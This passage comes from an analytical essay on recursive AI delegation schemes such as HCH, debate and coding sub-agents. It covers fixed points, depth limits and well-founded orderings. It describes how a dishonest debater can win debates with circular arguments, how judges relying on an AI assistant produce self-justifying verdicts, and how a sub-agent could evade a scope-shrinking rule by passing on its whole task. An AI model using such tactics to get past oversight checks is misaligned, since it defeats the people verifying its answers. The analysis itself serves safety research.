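Repeating the debate raises these odds. If each debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, Bob needs about 3,070 independent debates for a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. That is a lot for one question, but far fewer than the 99¹⁰ (about 9 × 10¹⁹) claims at the bottom of the full tree.

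Nobody can do much better without further assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different, any method that only puts questions to the human judge needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^*d*. For a sensitivity of 2 and a depth of 10, being right 95 percent of the time takes at least 922 questions. The protocol's guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it covers every question, not just the average. But like prover-estimator debate, the protocol rejects some honest arguments. For example, a mathematical proof that needs all ten of its steps to be right has a sensitivity of 10, so Alice loses with it if the limit is lower.

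The proof behind the formula assumes that the judge is right about whatever claim the debate ends on, including one that a dishonest Alice has steered it towards. In the free-route argument, each step has only one subclaim, so the sensitivity is 1, and 1/1^*d* is 1 at any depth. This appears to mean that Bob always catches Alice, even though he can only follow her round the loop. After ten levels, the judge still has to decide whether A has a free route. A judge who could do that correctly could have answered the original question without a debate. If the judge can't, and accepts the claim because every step was valid, Alice wins every time.

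The protocol includes an agreed rule for rejecting bad decompositions. This rule could exclude circular arguments if it required subclaims to be simpler than the claim they support. Checking only that the claim would be true if its subclaims were true isn't enough, since Alice's steps pass that check.

### Judges who ask the machine

In practice, people might have help settling the final claims. Irving and colleagues proposed saving human time by training a model to predict the judge's decisions and letting it judge most debates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant trained by debate is safe. Its ideal standard is a full tree of arguments with simulated human judges at every leaf. This works only if the human judgements are not systematically wrong and the simulation does not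 systematically misrepresent them.

Suppose a debate about the bridge comes down to whether a certain steel stays strong at −30 °C. The judge isn't a metallurgist and asks an AI assistant, which says yes. The assistant learned this from the verdicts in earlier debates, whose judges had asked an earlier version of the assistant. The debate about the bridge has a finite depth and ends with a human verdict, but that verdict is a self-justifying answer. The rules of the debate don't prevent this because the circle runs through the judge, to whom they don't apply.

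Repeating the debate doesn't help in this case. If the steel is brittle and the judge always accepts the assistant's answer, Bob's chance of winning on that claim is zero rather than 1 in 1,024, however many debates he gets. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry about systematic ones. An error that each judge takes from the same assistant is systematic. They also propose to continue debate training after deployment, so a wrong verdict could carry over into the next model.

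They suggest testing human judgement against known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that success there may not carry over to questions without known answers. They also list overreliance on the AI as a risk to address, because it could make people's own judgement worse. In the steel example, a judge could avoid the circular argument by looking up the result of a cold-impact test, if someone had run one.

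## What does a depth limit fix, and what does it cost?

The debate about the steel had a fixed depth and still ended in a circular answer, because the judge at the bottom had to answer and could only ask the assistant. With any depth limit, the agents on the lowest level will sometimes need a reply they can't get, so the scheme needs a rule for what they do then.

Suppose a scheme has *n* levels of agents, and an agent on level *n* receives the original question. Each agent can consult agents one level down, except on level 1, where agents have nobody to consult. Under a *silence rule*, a level 1 agent who needs a reply gives no answer, and neither does any agent who needs that answer to continue. Under a *guessing rule*, the level 1 agent has to answer anyway.

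With the silence rule, each level adds one round to the process of filling in the table from nothing, so the scheme's answers are exactly the *n*th stage of the least fixed point. The agent at the top therefore answers only questions of rank *n* or less, and its answers are always the grounded ones, so self-justifying answers can't occur. But grounded questions of higher rank also go unanswered, and an outside observer can't tell from a blank whether the question needed one more level or could never have had an answer.

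The guessing rule also gives the grounded answer to every question of rank *n* or less. Each level above the first is equivalent to one exact round of training, with the level 1 guesses as the starting table, so the earlier convergence proof applies. But the guessing rule also answers all the other questions. If a level 1 agent guesses "safe" on a self-repeating question, the level 2 agent repeats it, and with ten levels the top agent reports "safe". This looks like the result of ten levels of deliberation, but nine of the agents only repeated the level 1 guess. The answer to the liar question flips at each level, so a level 1 guess of "yes" comes out as "yes" if the number of levels is odd and "no" if it is even.

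Language models tend to follow the guessing rule, because they nearly always write something. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested a recursive system on finding a made-up "magic number" hidden in a long text. In one run with two layers of sub-calls, the model instead answered from its training data, listing 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang blames the deep recursion, but the output doesn't show which call produced the guess.

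### Changing the depth and the guess

We can find some unsupported answers by running the same question several times with different depths and different guesses at the bottom. Here are four of the earlier questions, first with bottom agents that guess "no" when stuck, then with agents that guess "yes".

| Question | Guess "no": 1, 2, 3, 4 levels | Guess "yes": 1, 2, 3, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Q2: repeats Q1, which is yes | no, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes, yes |
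| Q3: repeats itself | no, no, no, no | yes, yes, yes, yes |
| Q4: reverses itself | no, yes, no, yes | yes, no, yes, no |
| Q7: yes, whatever Q7 is | no, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes, yes |

If an answer changes with the guess, its question can't have rank *n* or less, so either the question is ungrounded or the limit is too low. Raising the limit will eventually settle the answer to a grounded question, as it does for Q2, but the answer to Q3 depends on the guess at every depth. Raising the limit without also changing the guess would miss this dependence, because Q3's answer stays the same at every depth when the guess is fixed.

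An answer that stays the same may still be ungrounded, as Q7 shows. Two sets of guesses may also be too few to reveal that an answer depends on them. Suppose an agent asks Q3 and Q5 (Q5 and Q6 are the manager and the deputy) and says yes if the two replies match. If all the bottom agents guess alike, the replies always match and the agent says yes. If they guess "yes" for Q3 but "no" for Q5 and Q6, the replies differ and it says no.

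Trying every combination of guesses would catch this, but if the bottom agents might have to guess on 20 questions, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If we could try them all, we wouldn't need to vary the depth, because extra levels at the bottom only replace the guesses with a set of answers we would already have tried. So an answer that is the same for every combination at depth *n* is also the same at every greater depth, as long as agents always finish once they have their replies.

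If each agent consults two others, adding a level also roughly doubles the number of agents, from 1,023 at ten levels to 2,047 at eleven. Changing the guess only takes another run of the same size. With a language model, we could tell the bottom agents to say "safe" when unsure in one run and "unsafe" in the next. This might cause false alarms, since the instruction could also sway a model on questions it was able to work out.

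### When "don't know" counts as an answer

The silence rule works only if agents who are missing a necessary reply stay silent. People and language models often draw a conclusion instead. Suppose question R asks whether the bridge passed its inspection, and question S asks whether there is a certificate. R's agent asks S. It answers "no" if S's agent doesn't know, and otherwise repeats the reply. S's agent asks the district office, which asks the inspector, who remembers signing the certificate. S therefore has the answer "yes" at rank 3.

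| Levels | Inspector | District office | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | don't know | don't know | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | don't know | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With three levels, R's agent is on level 3, S's agent is on level 2, and the district office is on level 1, where it can't reach the inspector. R's agent therefore answers no. This answer is wrong, even though nobody guessed and everyone reported honestly. With a fourth level, R's agent would answer yes.

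The one-step operator is no longer monotone, because filling in the blank for S changes R's entry from "no" to "yes". Results that relied on monotonicity can now fail, so an answer may change after it appears, and there may be no fixed point. For example, an agent might ask its own question and answer "no" if it hears "yes", and "yes" if it hears "no" or nothing. Each round changes its entry, whether that entry was "yes", "no" or blank, so there is no fixed point.

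Logic programmers faced this problem in the 1980s, because their programs infer "not *p*" when they fail to derive *p*. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed *stable models* in 1988. To find one, we guess the complete set of claims that hold, and use this guess only to settle conditions such as "S has no answer". The remaining rules contain no such conditions, so they are monotone and have a least fixed point. If it equals the guessed set, that set is a stable model. This excludes any claim supported only by itself, because we compute the least fixed point by starting with no claims and adding only those that the rules derive from claims already added.

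The well-founded semantics of Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf gives a single table in which some entries may be undefined. One way to compute it starts by assuming that no claim has an answer, so every "has no answer" condition succeeds and we derive too much. We then use this overestimate to recheck the conditions. Fewer succeed, so we derive too little, but whatever we derive is safe. We continue, using each estimate to compute the next, until neither the overestimate nor the underestimate changes. Claims in the underestimate are true, claims outside the overestimate are false, and the rest are undefined.

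For the bridge, the overestimate contains "yes" for S and both "yes" and "no" for R. Because S has an answer, the condition "S has no answer" fails at the next step, which removes R's "no" and leaves its "yes". This works because every chain of reasoning runs to its end before anyone draws a conclusion from a missing answer. An agent at a depth limit has to stop before then, so it treats a question that has no answer yet as one that will never have an answer.

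The two theories differ on loops. In the last row of this table, two guards each plan to lock the gate unless the other says yes to locking it.

| Rule | Answer as levels increase | Well-founded semantics | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: no if S doesn't know, otherwise the same as S | no, no, no, then always yes | yes | One, with yes |
| An agent says yes unless it hears its own yes | yes, no, yes, no | Undefined | None |
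| Each guard says yes unless the other does | both yes, both no, both yes, both no | Both undefined | Two, with a different guard saying yes in each |

A depth limit with an odd number of levels would have both guards lock the gate, and an even number would leave it open.

### Timeouts

A timeout is a depth limit measured in seconds, and agent systems usually report it to the caller as a message. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a parent agent can send each row of a spreadsheet to a separate worker. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, each worker has 1,800 seconds by default, and Codex marks a row with an error if its worker exits without reporting a result. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that when a server error cuts off a sub-agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a waiting parent gets any text written so far and a note that the sub-agent didn't finish.

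These labels are useful because they distinguish "found nothing" from "didn't finish". But the parent is a language model, and nothing forces it to treat the two differently. Suppose S takes 1,000 seconds, and the parent treats a timeout as "no". It would answer R correctly under Codex's default timeout of 1,800 seconds, but wrongly under the 900 seconds in a sample configuration from OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the manual of an open-source agent. If S took 2,000 seconds on a busy day, the parent would be wrong under both settings.

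Some missing replies don't matter, as with the manager who needs only one report of a crack. But a parent needs every reply before it can report that there are no cracks. If any are missing, it should say that the check is incomplete, and its own caller has to treat that answer as a blank too.

### What a depth limit rules out

Even with careful agents, a limit loses the grounded questions of higher rank. Yang and colleagues worked out how much this can cost in principle. In their model, each agent has a context window whose size grows polynomially with the length of the question, and agents that are waiting for a reply take up no room in anyone else's window. What the system can solve depends on how deeply it can delegate:

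| Layers of delegation | Problems the system can solve |
|---|---|
| None | P: solvable in polynomial time |
| Any fixed number, from one upwards | PSPACE: solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| Unlimited | EXPTIME: solvable in exponential time |

Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME, and most researchers believe that EXPTIME also contains problems outside PSPACE. One of the hardest problems in EXPTIME is deciding who wins from a given Go position on a board of any size.

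One layer of delegation is enough for PSPACE. A dispatcher starts a worker, which runs until its context is nearly full and then returns a summary. The dispatcher gives the summary to a new worker and repeats the process until the problem is solved.

A system with 300 layers, like a system with one, can only solve problems in PSPACE. A computer can simulate the system one call at a time by storing the context of every agent in the current chain of calls, and a fixed number of contexts of polynomial length fits in polynomial memory. The same argument holds if the depth limit grows polynomially with the length *n* of the question, though Yang and colleagues don't discuss this case. For example, *n*² levels with *n*³ symbols each take *n*⁵ symbols in total. So if EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, solving the additional problems requires a depth that grows faster than any polynomial.

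Yang and colleagues note that their construction may need exponential depth. If an agent's working memory has 50 bits, that could mean about 2⁵⁰ (1.1 quadrillion) levels, which would take about 36 million years to descend at one level per second. Their basic model also doesn't store answers for reuse. If answering each question requires asking the previous one twice, a question of rank 30 takes about 1.07 billion runs, compared with 30 if the system stores its answers. The theorems show that a depth limit matters in principle, but not that a coding agent would benefit from four layers instead of three. Yang and colleagues also capped the number of steps in their own experiments.

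### Letting a question find its own level

A more practical problem is that someone has to set the limit before knowing how much depth the question needs. Kripke made this objection to Alfred Tarski's theory of truth, which avoids the liar by dividing language into levels. The lowest level doesn't contain the word "true". The next has "true₁", which applies only to sentences of the lowest level, the one after that has "true₂" for sentences that may contain "true₁", and so on. No sentence can be about its own truth, so neither the liar nor the truth-teller can arise.

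Suppose someone says that all of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false. On Tarski's approach, the word "false" needs a subscript higher than the level of any of those statements. But Nixon may have said that Haldeman told the truth in calling Dean a liar, and the level of that remark depends on what Dean said. The speaker usually can't know all this, and if the subscript is too low, the statement won't cover everything the speaker meant. Kripke concludes that a statement should be able to "seek its own level", which depends on the facts. Fixed levels also prevent Dean and Nixon from each calling the other's statement false, because each statement would need a higher level than the other.

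A manager who gives a deputy three levels of delegation to find out whether a bridge is safe is in the same position as the speaker, because the question might need two levels or nine, depending on whom the deputy has to ask. But fixed levels provide a guarantee. Kripke accepts that if sentences may seek their own level, we apparently also have to allow risky sentences, which may turn out to have no truth value. Likewise, without a depth limit, some questions may never get an answer.

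Under the silence rule, we can find how many levels a question needs by running the scheme with one level, then two, then three, and stopping at the first answer. This answer is final because filled entries never change. If each agent consults two others, all the runs up to depth *n* together use fewer than twice as many agents as the last run alone. We still need a budget, because we would otherwise keep adding levels forever when a question is ungrounded.

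The guessing rule doesn't allow this, because it always produces an answer on the first run. The method also fails when agents react to "don't know". It would stop at R's wrong "no" after one level.

### Stopping at random

Chance can also end a chain. Suppose that each agent, on receiving a question, answers it alone with probability *e* and otherwise follows its usual rule. For the self-repeating question, let *q* be the probability that an agent working alone says yes, and *p* the probability that the scheme does. Then

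*p* = *eq* + (1 − *e*)*p*.

Subtracting (1 − *e*)*p* from both sides leaves *ep* = *eq*, so *p* = *q* whenever *e* is above zero. Any value of *p* would be consistent without the random stop, but adding it leaves only one, even if *e* is as small as 0.01. At that value, the chain has 100 agents on average, and the answer is the unaided opinion of the last one. The answer is no longer self-justifying, but the other agents contribute nothing to it.

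The liar question also has a unique probability of a yes answer. Its equation is *p* = *eq* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*), so if an agent alone would answer yes 90 percent of the time (*q* = 0.9) and *e* is 0.1, the scheme's answer is yes about 52 percent of the time.

Random stopping works much less well when agents make several calls. Suppose each agent answers alone with probability 0.25 and otherwise consults two others. Let *x* be the probability that the whole tree of calls is finite. The tree is finite if the first agent answers alone, or if it makes two calls and both of their trees are finite, so

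*x* = 0.25 + 0.75*x*².

This equation has two solutions, 1/3 and 1. The chance that the tree ends within one level is 0.25, within two levels 0.297, and within three levels 0.316. These chances approach 1/3 as the number of levels grows, so 1/3 is the right solution. It is another least fixed point, built up from nothing. The tree therefore goes on forever two times out of three.

An answer with no support can also survive the random stops. Suppose an agent working alone never says yes, while an agent that makes two calls says yes if either reply is yes. No yes can ever start, so the scheme should never say yes. But the equation is now

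*p* = 0.75 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²),

and *p* = 2/3 satisfies it as well as *p* = 0. A model could consistently say yes two thirds of the time, with each yes resting on another further down.

The tree is certain to be finite only if each agent answers alone with probability at least 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of calls it makes otherwise. That is half the time for two calls and 90 percent for ten. At exactly half, a two-call tree always ends, but its average size is infinite. At 60 percent, the average is five agents, which leaves little delegation.

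### Limits in current systems

Most deployed systems use a fixed limit. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores a long prompt in a programming environment, outside the model's context. The model writes code to examine the prompt and can call a model on pieces of it. At the standard depth of 1, these calls go to an ordinary language model that can't make calls of its own. Coding agents have similar limits, which users can change.

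| System | Layers of sub-agents by default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive language models | 1 | An ordinary model answers the call |
| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | The sub-agent can't delegate |
| Claude Code (November 2026) | 3 | The sub-agent does the work itself |
| OpenClaw | 5, which is also the maximum | The sub-agent can't delegate |

In Claude Code, sub-agents at the depth limit don't have the tool for starting others, except for forks. A fork is a sub-agent that inherits its parent's whole conversation. It keeps the tool but gets an error if it tries to use it. In Codex, a source code change, *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)*, similarly switches off an agent's collaboration feature when the agent reaches the maximum depth.

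None of these limits enforces the silence rule. An agent that can't delegate further does what it can alone and returns some text, which may be a guess. Coding agents are still in a better position than the judge in the steel debate, because they can often support their answers by reading the file or running the test themselves.

OpenAI recommends keeping the depth limit at 1, mainly because a higher limit can let a broad instruction to delegate make agents multiply repeatedly, which uses more tokens, time and computing power. A depth limit alone doesn't bound the total work, because an agent can keep making new calls at the same level. Claude Code allows 20 sub-agents to run at once by default, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session. In one of Wang's runs, a model spent over 12 minutes on a question about which label was more common in a list, and kept making new calls to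 check answers it already had.

Experiments disagree about whether more depth improves accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0, where the model can write code but not make calls, to 3. These are some of their scores, in percent:

| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries in a long list | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
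| GPT-5, questions about a code repository | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about a code repository | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, labelling and counting entries | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, research across 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

GPT-5 gained most on the pairs task, where the work grows with the square of the list's length. That test had only 20 questions, but the score rose with each increase in depth. Qwen3-Coder did worse on average with more depth. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors, which deeper recursion spreads to the sub-calls.

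Wang found that going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered accuracy or left it unchanged for two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In the magic-number task, DeepSeek's accuracy was 100 percent without recursion, 85 percent at depth 1 and 70 percent at depth 2, and the average time rose from 3.6 to 89.3 and then 344.5 seconds. Each figure comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the drop from 85 to 70 percent is a difference of three answers and could be due to chance. The increase in time is much less likely to be.

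All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle depth better. The scores also don't distinguish grounded answers from lucky guesses. Doing so would require runs with different guesses at the deepest level of delegation. Instead of a fixed depth limit, Ehrlich and Blackman require a sub-agent that delegates to keep part of the work for itself.

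## Do well-founded orderings do better?

A depth limit restricts how many times agents may delegate, but one could instead restrict what they may ask. In a 2018 comment on paulfchristiano's post, Richard Kennaway couldn't see how HCH would ever stop consulting itself. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, so does the perfect copy of Hugh inside it, and so does the next copy. If one copy answers alone, something must make him different from the copy before.

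Kennaway then suggested a fix, in which Hugh asks the machine only about questions that are "smaller" than the one he received, in some well-ordered sense, and does the rest of the work himself. The copies of Hugh are still identical, but they receive different questions, and eventually one of them has nothing smaller to ask about.

Kennaway doubted this would gain much, because Hugh would get the same answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. But speed may be all that matters for hard problems, since one person would need about 3 million years to do all the thinking in the ten-level tree that cousin_it proposed in the same comments.

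### Why only one set of answers fits

An ordering is well-founded if every chain of ever smaller items ends. The whole numbers from 0 upwards qualify, because a chain that starts at 1,000 can go down at most 1,000 times. The positive fractions don't, because the chain 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never ends.

Suppose the questions in a scheme have a well-founded ordering. Suppose also that each agent, whatever replies it receives, consults others only about questions strictly smaller than its own, and always finishes once it has its replies. Then exactly one table without blanks is a fixed point, and it is the least fixed point.

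To prove this, suppose some question is blank in the least fixed point. The agent answering it would have finished if every reply had arrived, so that agent must have asked a smaller question that is also blank. Repeating this argument gives an endless chain of ever smaller questions, which the ordering rules out. The least fixed point therefore has no blanks. Any other fixed point would have to extend it by filling in blanks, so it is the only fixed point.

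The answers are unique even if some agents draw conclusions from missing replies. If two filled fixed points differed, we could pick a question on which they differ while agreeing on every smaller one. Its agent would receive the same replies from both tables and so give the same answer in both, which is a contradiction. In the earlier inspection certificate example, a depth limit of three made an agent answer "no" because the certificate question hadn't been settled yet. The inspector, the district office and the two agents above them form a descending chain, so the only consistent table has the correct "yes".

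### What could "smaller" mean?

The theorem works with any well-founded ordering, but the choice affects which questions agents can ask and what can still go wrong.

| Ordering | What it allows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the problem | Splitting a list or a range of numbers into shorter ones | Some of the most useful subquestions aren't smaller |
| Remaining budget | Any question, including the same one again | Agents can use up the budget without working on the question |
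| Time of publication | Relying on any older document | The oldest document may contain a guess, and people can edit a page without changing its date |
| Number of steps left | Claims about routes, computations and other things that end | Someone has to supply the number, and some true claims have none |

Size works well for the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used, such as applying a reshuffling many times, which reduces to applying it half as many times. It can be a bad guide in mathematics. Suppose Hugh wants to show that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always a square. If he knows only that the first nine add up to some square, he can't tell whether adding the tenth, 19, gives another. If he instead tries to show that the sum is always *n*², he can use the fact that the first nine add up to 81, and 81 + 19 = 10². The stronger claim is easier to prove, but it isn't obviously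 smaller. Ranking questions by difficulty would allow Hugh to turn to the stronger claim, but nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is.

Dates have a different weakness. If we date every answer in the debate about brittle steel, the circle between judges and assistant disappears. Version 5 of the assistant relies on verdicts that relied on version 4, and so on down to version 1, whose answer may have been a guess. The chain is well-founded even though no judge or version of the assistant in it has tested the steel.

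### The same question with one unit less

Ought's review describes how a budget could work. Each person receives a question and a number of calls, and decides how many each subquestion may use. When an answer comes back, the system deducts the calls the subquestion actually used. Unlike a depth limit, this caps the total work.

Suppose Hugh is asked "Is the bridge safe?" with a budget of 100. He uses one unit and passes the same question on with 99. The next Hugh passes it on with 98, and so on. The budget falls every time, so the ordering is well-founded and only one set of answers is consistent. But the hundredth Hugh has no budget left to pass on and must answer alone. If his instructions are to say "safe" when unsure, the first Hugh will also answer "safe", even though none of the hundred has worked on the question.

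A depth limit is an ordering of the same kind. We can treat each call as a question paired with the number of levels left, and every consultation lowers that number. As long as agents on the bottom level must guess, even the self-repeating question Q3 then has exactly one consistent answer at each depth, which the guess determines.

An ordering on calls therefore guarantees that delegation ends, but not that anyone reasons about the question. Whether anyone does depends on the rule for the last agent. "Is the bridge safe, with a budget of 100?" is formally a grounded question, which supports Kriener's complaint that formal groundedness is easy to achieve. A more useful test is whether the question still has a rank without the budget. It does if someone down the chain would inspect the bridge however large the budget was, but not if each Hugh would simply pass the question on.

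Repeating a question with a smaller budget can still lead to progress. Ought also describes a method in which a series of workers each get 15 minutes on the same question. Each worker sees the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer, and can leave notes for the next. As in the bridge example, the question stays the same and the budget falls by one each time, but here the notes can improve. Someone who saw only the questions and budgets couldn't tell the two cases apart.

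### Ranks as certificates

Someone can prove that an answer is grounded by numbering the claims it rests on. A checker then tests each claim separately, to see whether its agent would give that answer when consulting only lower-numbered claims. If every claim passes, they are all grounded. The agent for the lowest-numbered claim must have answered without relying on any other claim, and each later agent can have relied only on claims already shown to be grounded.

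The converse also holds, because the ranks of grounded questions always pass this test. A claim is therefore grounded exactly when such a numbering exists. The numbers don't have to be the true ranks and can have gaps between them, so Q1 and Q2 pass with 1 and 2, or with 10 and 500. The manager's and deputy's verdicts can't pass, because each would need a higher number than the other.

In *A uniform approach to logic programming semantics*, Hitzler and Wendt (2003) proved results of this kind for logic programs. When no rule contains "not", the least fixed point is the only model of the rules whose true claims can be numbered so that each follows by some rule from true claims with lower numbers. When rules may contain "not", false claims need numbers too, and each rule that could establish a false claim must have a condition that fails at a lower number. The least fixed point of Kripke's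 type is then the largest model with such a numbering.

In the free-route debate, the judge could require Alice to state the number of roads left. If she says A has a free route of seven roads, she must next say B has one of six, and her count reaches zero before she reaches the coast. The judge only has to compare neighbouring statements. Alice could try to outlast the debate by claiming a route of 1,048,576 roads, but Bob can ask her to name the town halfway along and then choose which half to dispute. Repeating this 20 times narrows the dispute to a single road.

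Bob's argument needs a looser rule. He says that A has no free route partly because B has none, and that B has none because A has none, so neither denial can have the lower number. Hitzler and Wendt show that the well-founded semantics, under which Bob's argument works, comes from letting a false claim rest on another false claim with the *same* number. A true claim must still rest on claims with strictly lower numbers.

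We can't relax the rule for true claims in the same way. Hitzler and Wendt consider a program with two rules, "*p* if *p*" and "*q* if not *p*". If *p* could support itself, the program would have two acceptable models, one where only *p* is true and one where only *q* is true, with no basis for choosing between them.

### Chains that never repeat

Vaniver, replying to Kennaway, suggested that Hugh could guard against loops by passing along the whole history of calls. If Hugh found his own question in the history, he would know he was in a loop. If there are only finitely many questions, this guarantees that the chain ends, because a chain without repeats can't be longer than the list of questions.

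Using the question history to prevent circular delegation doesn't make the answers any better supported. Suppose someone asks the manager about the bridge, and the manager asks the deputy. The deputy sees the manager's question in the history and has to answer alone, so the deputy's guess becomes the answer. If the person had asked the deputy first, the answer would have been the manager's guess.

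With infinitely many questions, a chain can go on forever without repeating. One example is Kripke's endless series, in which each sentence says that the next one is true. The sentences could consistently all be true or all be false. If we started with random guesses and trained on this series in exact rounds, every guess would move one place toward the start of the series each round. After 50 rounds, the answer to the first question would be the original guess for the fifty-first.

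An agent that rephrases its task at every hand-off can produce a similar chain. It receives "Is the bridge safe?" and asks a sub-agent to "determine whether the bridge can carry traffic". The sub-agent asks another to "assess the structural soundness of the crossing", and so on. A program that looks for identical wording finds no loop. A length limit makes the number of possible questions finite, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words can still form 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but agents would not run out of sensible ones in any useful time.

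Passing the history along can hide a repeated question, because each message contains a longer history than the last, so no two messages are identical. The check has to separate the question from the history and then decide whether differently worded questions mean the same thing. A language model could make that comparison, but it would sometimes be wrong.

A ban on repeated questions would also exclude some procedures that work. In the 2018 experiments, the procedure for finding the first step of a route began by asking the model for that first step.

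### Levels without a floor

Requiring each question to be on a lower level than the one before isn't enough if the levels have no bottom. In Tarski's hierarchy of languages, each language can describe truth only in the language below it, which seems to prevent circular talk about truth. But Kripke pointed out that logicians can easily construct an endless descending series of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next. He didn't know whether such a series could contain ungrounded sentences, "or even quite how to state the problem".

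According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, Albert Visser showed that paradoxes can arise in such a series. Visser's *Enayat Theories* (2019) dates the preprint of that work to 1985 and its publication to 1989. Stephen Yablo independently found a simpler version with a single truth predicate and published it in 1985. In Yablo's endless list, each sentence says that all the later ones are false.

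Suppose the first sentence is true. Then all the later ones are false, including the second. But the second sentence says that everything after it is false, which is the case, so it would have to be true as well as false. The first sentence therefore can't be true, and the same argument applies to every other sentence on the list. But if they are all false, the first sentence is true. No assignment of true and false works, even though no sentence refers to itself or to an earlier one.

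The philosopher Graham Priest objected that the paradox is circular, because the sentences all share a formula that refers to itself. Whichever side is right, the list has no end, and Yablo concluded that separate levels of language prevent paradox only if the series eventually reaches a bottom level.

Cutting the list short removes the contradiction and can hide that there was one. *Any theory that admits a Wigner's Friend type multi-agent paradox is logically contextual* (2025) points out that a finite version is consistent if the last sentence is true and all the others are false. In a list of ten, the tenth sentence is true, but it becomes false if we add an eleventh. The first sentence is false in every finite list of two or more sentences. Someone who kept lengthening the list would think the first sentence's truth value had settled, but in the endless version it has no consistent truth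 value.

Delegates can't reproduce Yablo's paradox exactly, because each of its sentences depends on infinitely many others. Suppose that all answers are yes or no, that every agent finishes no matter what answers it receives, and that no chain of possible consultations returns to its start. We can choose any finite set of questions and guess the answers to all the others. Since there are no loops, at least one agent in the set relies only on the guesses, so we can fill in its answer. Another relies only on the guesses and that answer, and we can continue this way until the whole set is filled in consistently. Because each agent's answer depends on only finitely many entries, the compactness theorem from logic then guarantees a table of answers that satisfies every agent at once.

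Endless chains without loops therefore always have at least one consistent set of answers. Kripke's series shows that they can have more than one, so the danger for a delegation scheme is a self-justifying answer rather than a contradiction.

### A rule that the scope must shrink

Ehrlich and Blackman tried to build a well-founded ordering into a working system. Their February 2026 paper describes Lossless Context Management, the memory system behind a coding agent called Volt. To start another sub-agent, a sub-agent must fill in two extra fields, one describing the part of the work it is handing over and the other describing the work it will still do itself. If it can't describe what it is keeping, the system rejects the call and instructs it to do the work directly.

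The rule has three exceptions. It doesn't apply to the root agent, which has no parent, or to read-only exploration agents, which can't start sub-agents. These exceptions are harmless because the first adds only one level and the second adds none. The third exception covers an agent that splits its work into two or more parallel tasks. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that parallel tasks are siblings and so don't form nested chains.

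Ehrlich and Blackman conclude that the rule provides a "structural guarantee of termination" and that Volt therefore needs no depth limit. They also saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but this is weak evidence for the rule. The evaluation questions required classifying and counting entries in long texts, and Volt handled them mostly by sending each entry to a separate model call that couldn't delegate. Ehrlich and Blackman report no comparison with the rule switched off.

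The guarantee has several gaps. The sub-agent, a language model, writes its own description of the work it is keeping, and the paper describes no independent check that the remaining work has shrunk. A sub-agent asked whether a bridge is safe could hand over "determine whether the bridge is safe" and keep "review the answer and format the report". If each sub-agent down the chain did the same, every agent would keep some work but pass on the same question.

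Even honest agents could go on delegating forever while the scope shrinks every time. For example, an agent might be asked to check that a formula holds for every whole number from 1 upwards. It checks 1 and hands over the numbers from 2 upwards. The next agent checks 2 and hands over the numbers from 3 upwards. Each agent does real work and delegates strictly less than it received, but the chain never ends. This ordering isn't well-founded, because an infinite collection can keep losing items forever. Tasks in ordinary language, such as "find any remaining bugs", often have no definite size, and nothing in the paper shows that their scopes have a well-founded ordering.

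The exception for parallel work also lets agents get around the rule. If sub-agents may use the parallel tool, one could split its job into "solve the whole problem" and "list the files", and the agent that received the first part could split it in the same way. A related tool, Agentic-Map, starts a full sub-agent for each item in a list, and those sub-agents can use Agentic-Map themselves. Ehrlich and Blackman say they have never seen this cause infinite recursion, probably because each level works on a smaller unit, such as the files within a repository. That explanation is sensible, but it depends on the agents choosing smaller units.

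The rule may still be useful, because an agent that has to say what it is keeping is probably less likely to pass on its whole task out of habit. To guarantee that delegation ends, though, the system would need a quantity it can measure itself, such as a whole number that it lowers at every call.

### How hard is it to tell?

If the table is finite and we can run every agent, we can easily decide which questions are grounded. For 1,000 questions, filling in an empty table takes at most about a million agent runs.

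No general method can decide whether a question is grounded in schemes with unlimited questions. For any computer program, an agent could be asked, "Does it stop if it continues from this state?" The agent runs one step and says yes if the program has stopped. Otherwise it asks the same question about the new state and repeats the reply. The original question is grounded exactly when the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

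Running the scheme can confirm that a question is grounded, but not that it is ungrounded. Showing that *every* question in a scheme is grounded is harder still, because no finite amount of running can confirm it.

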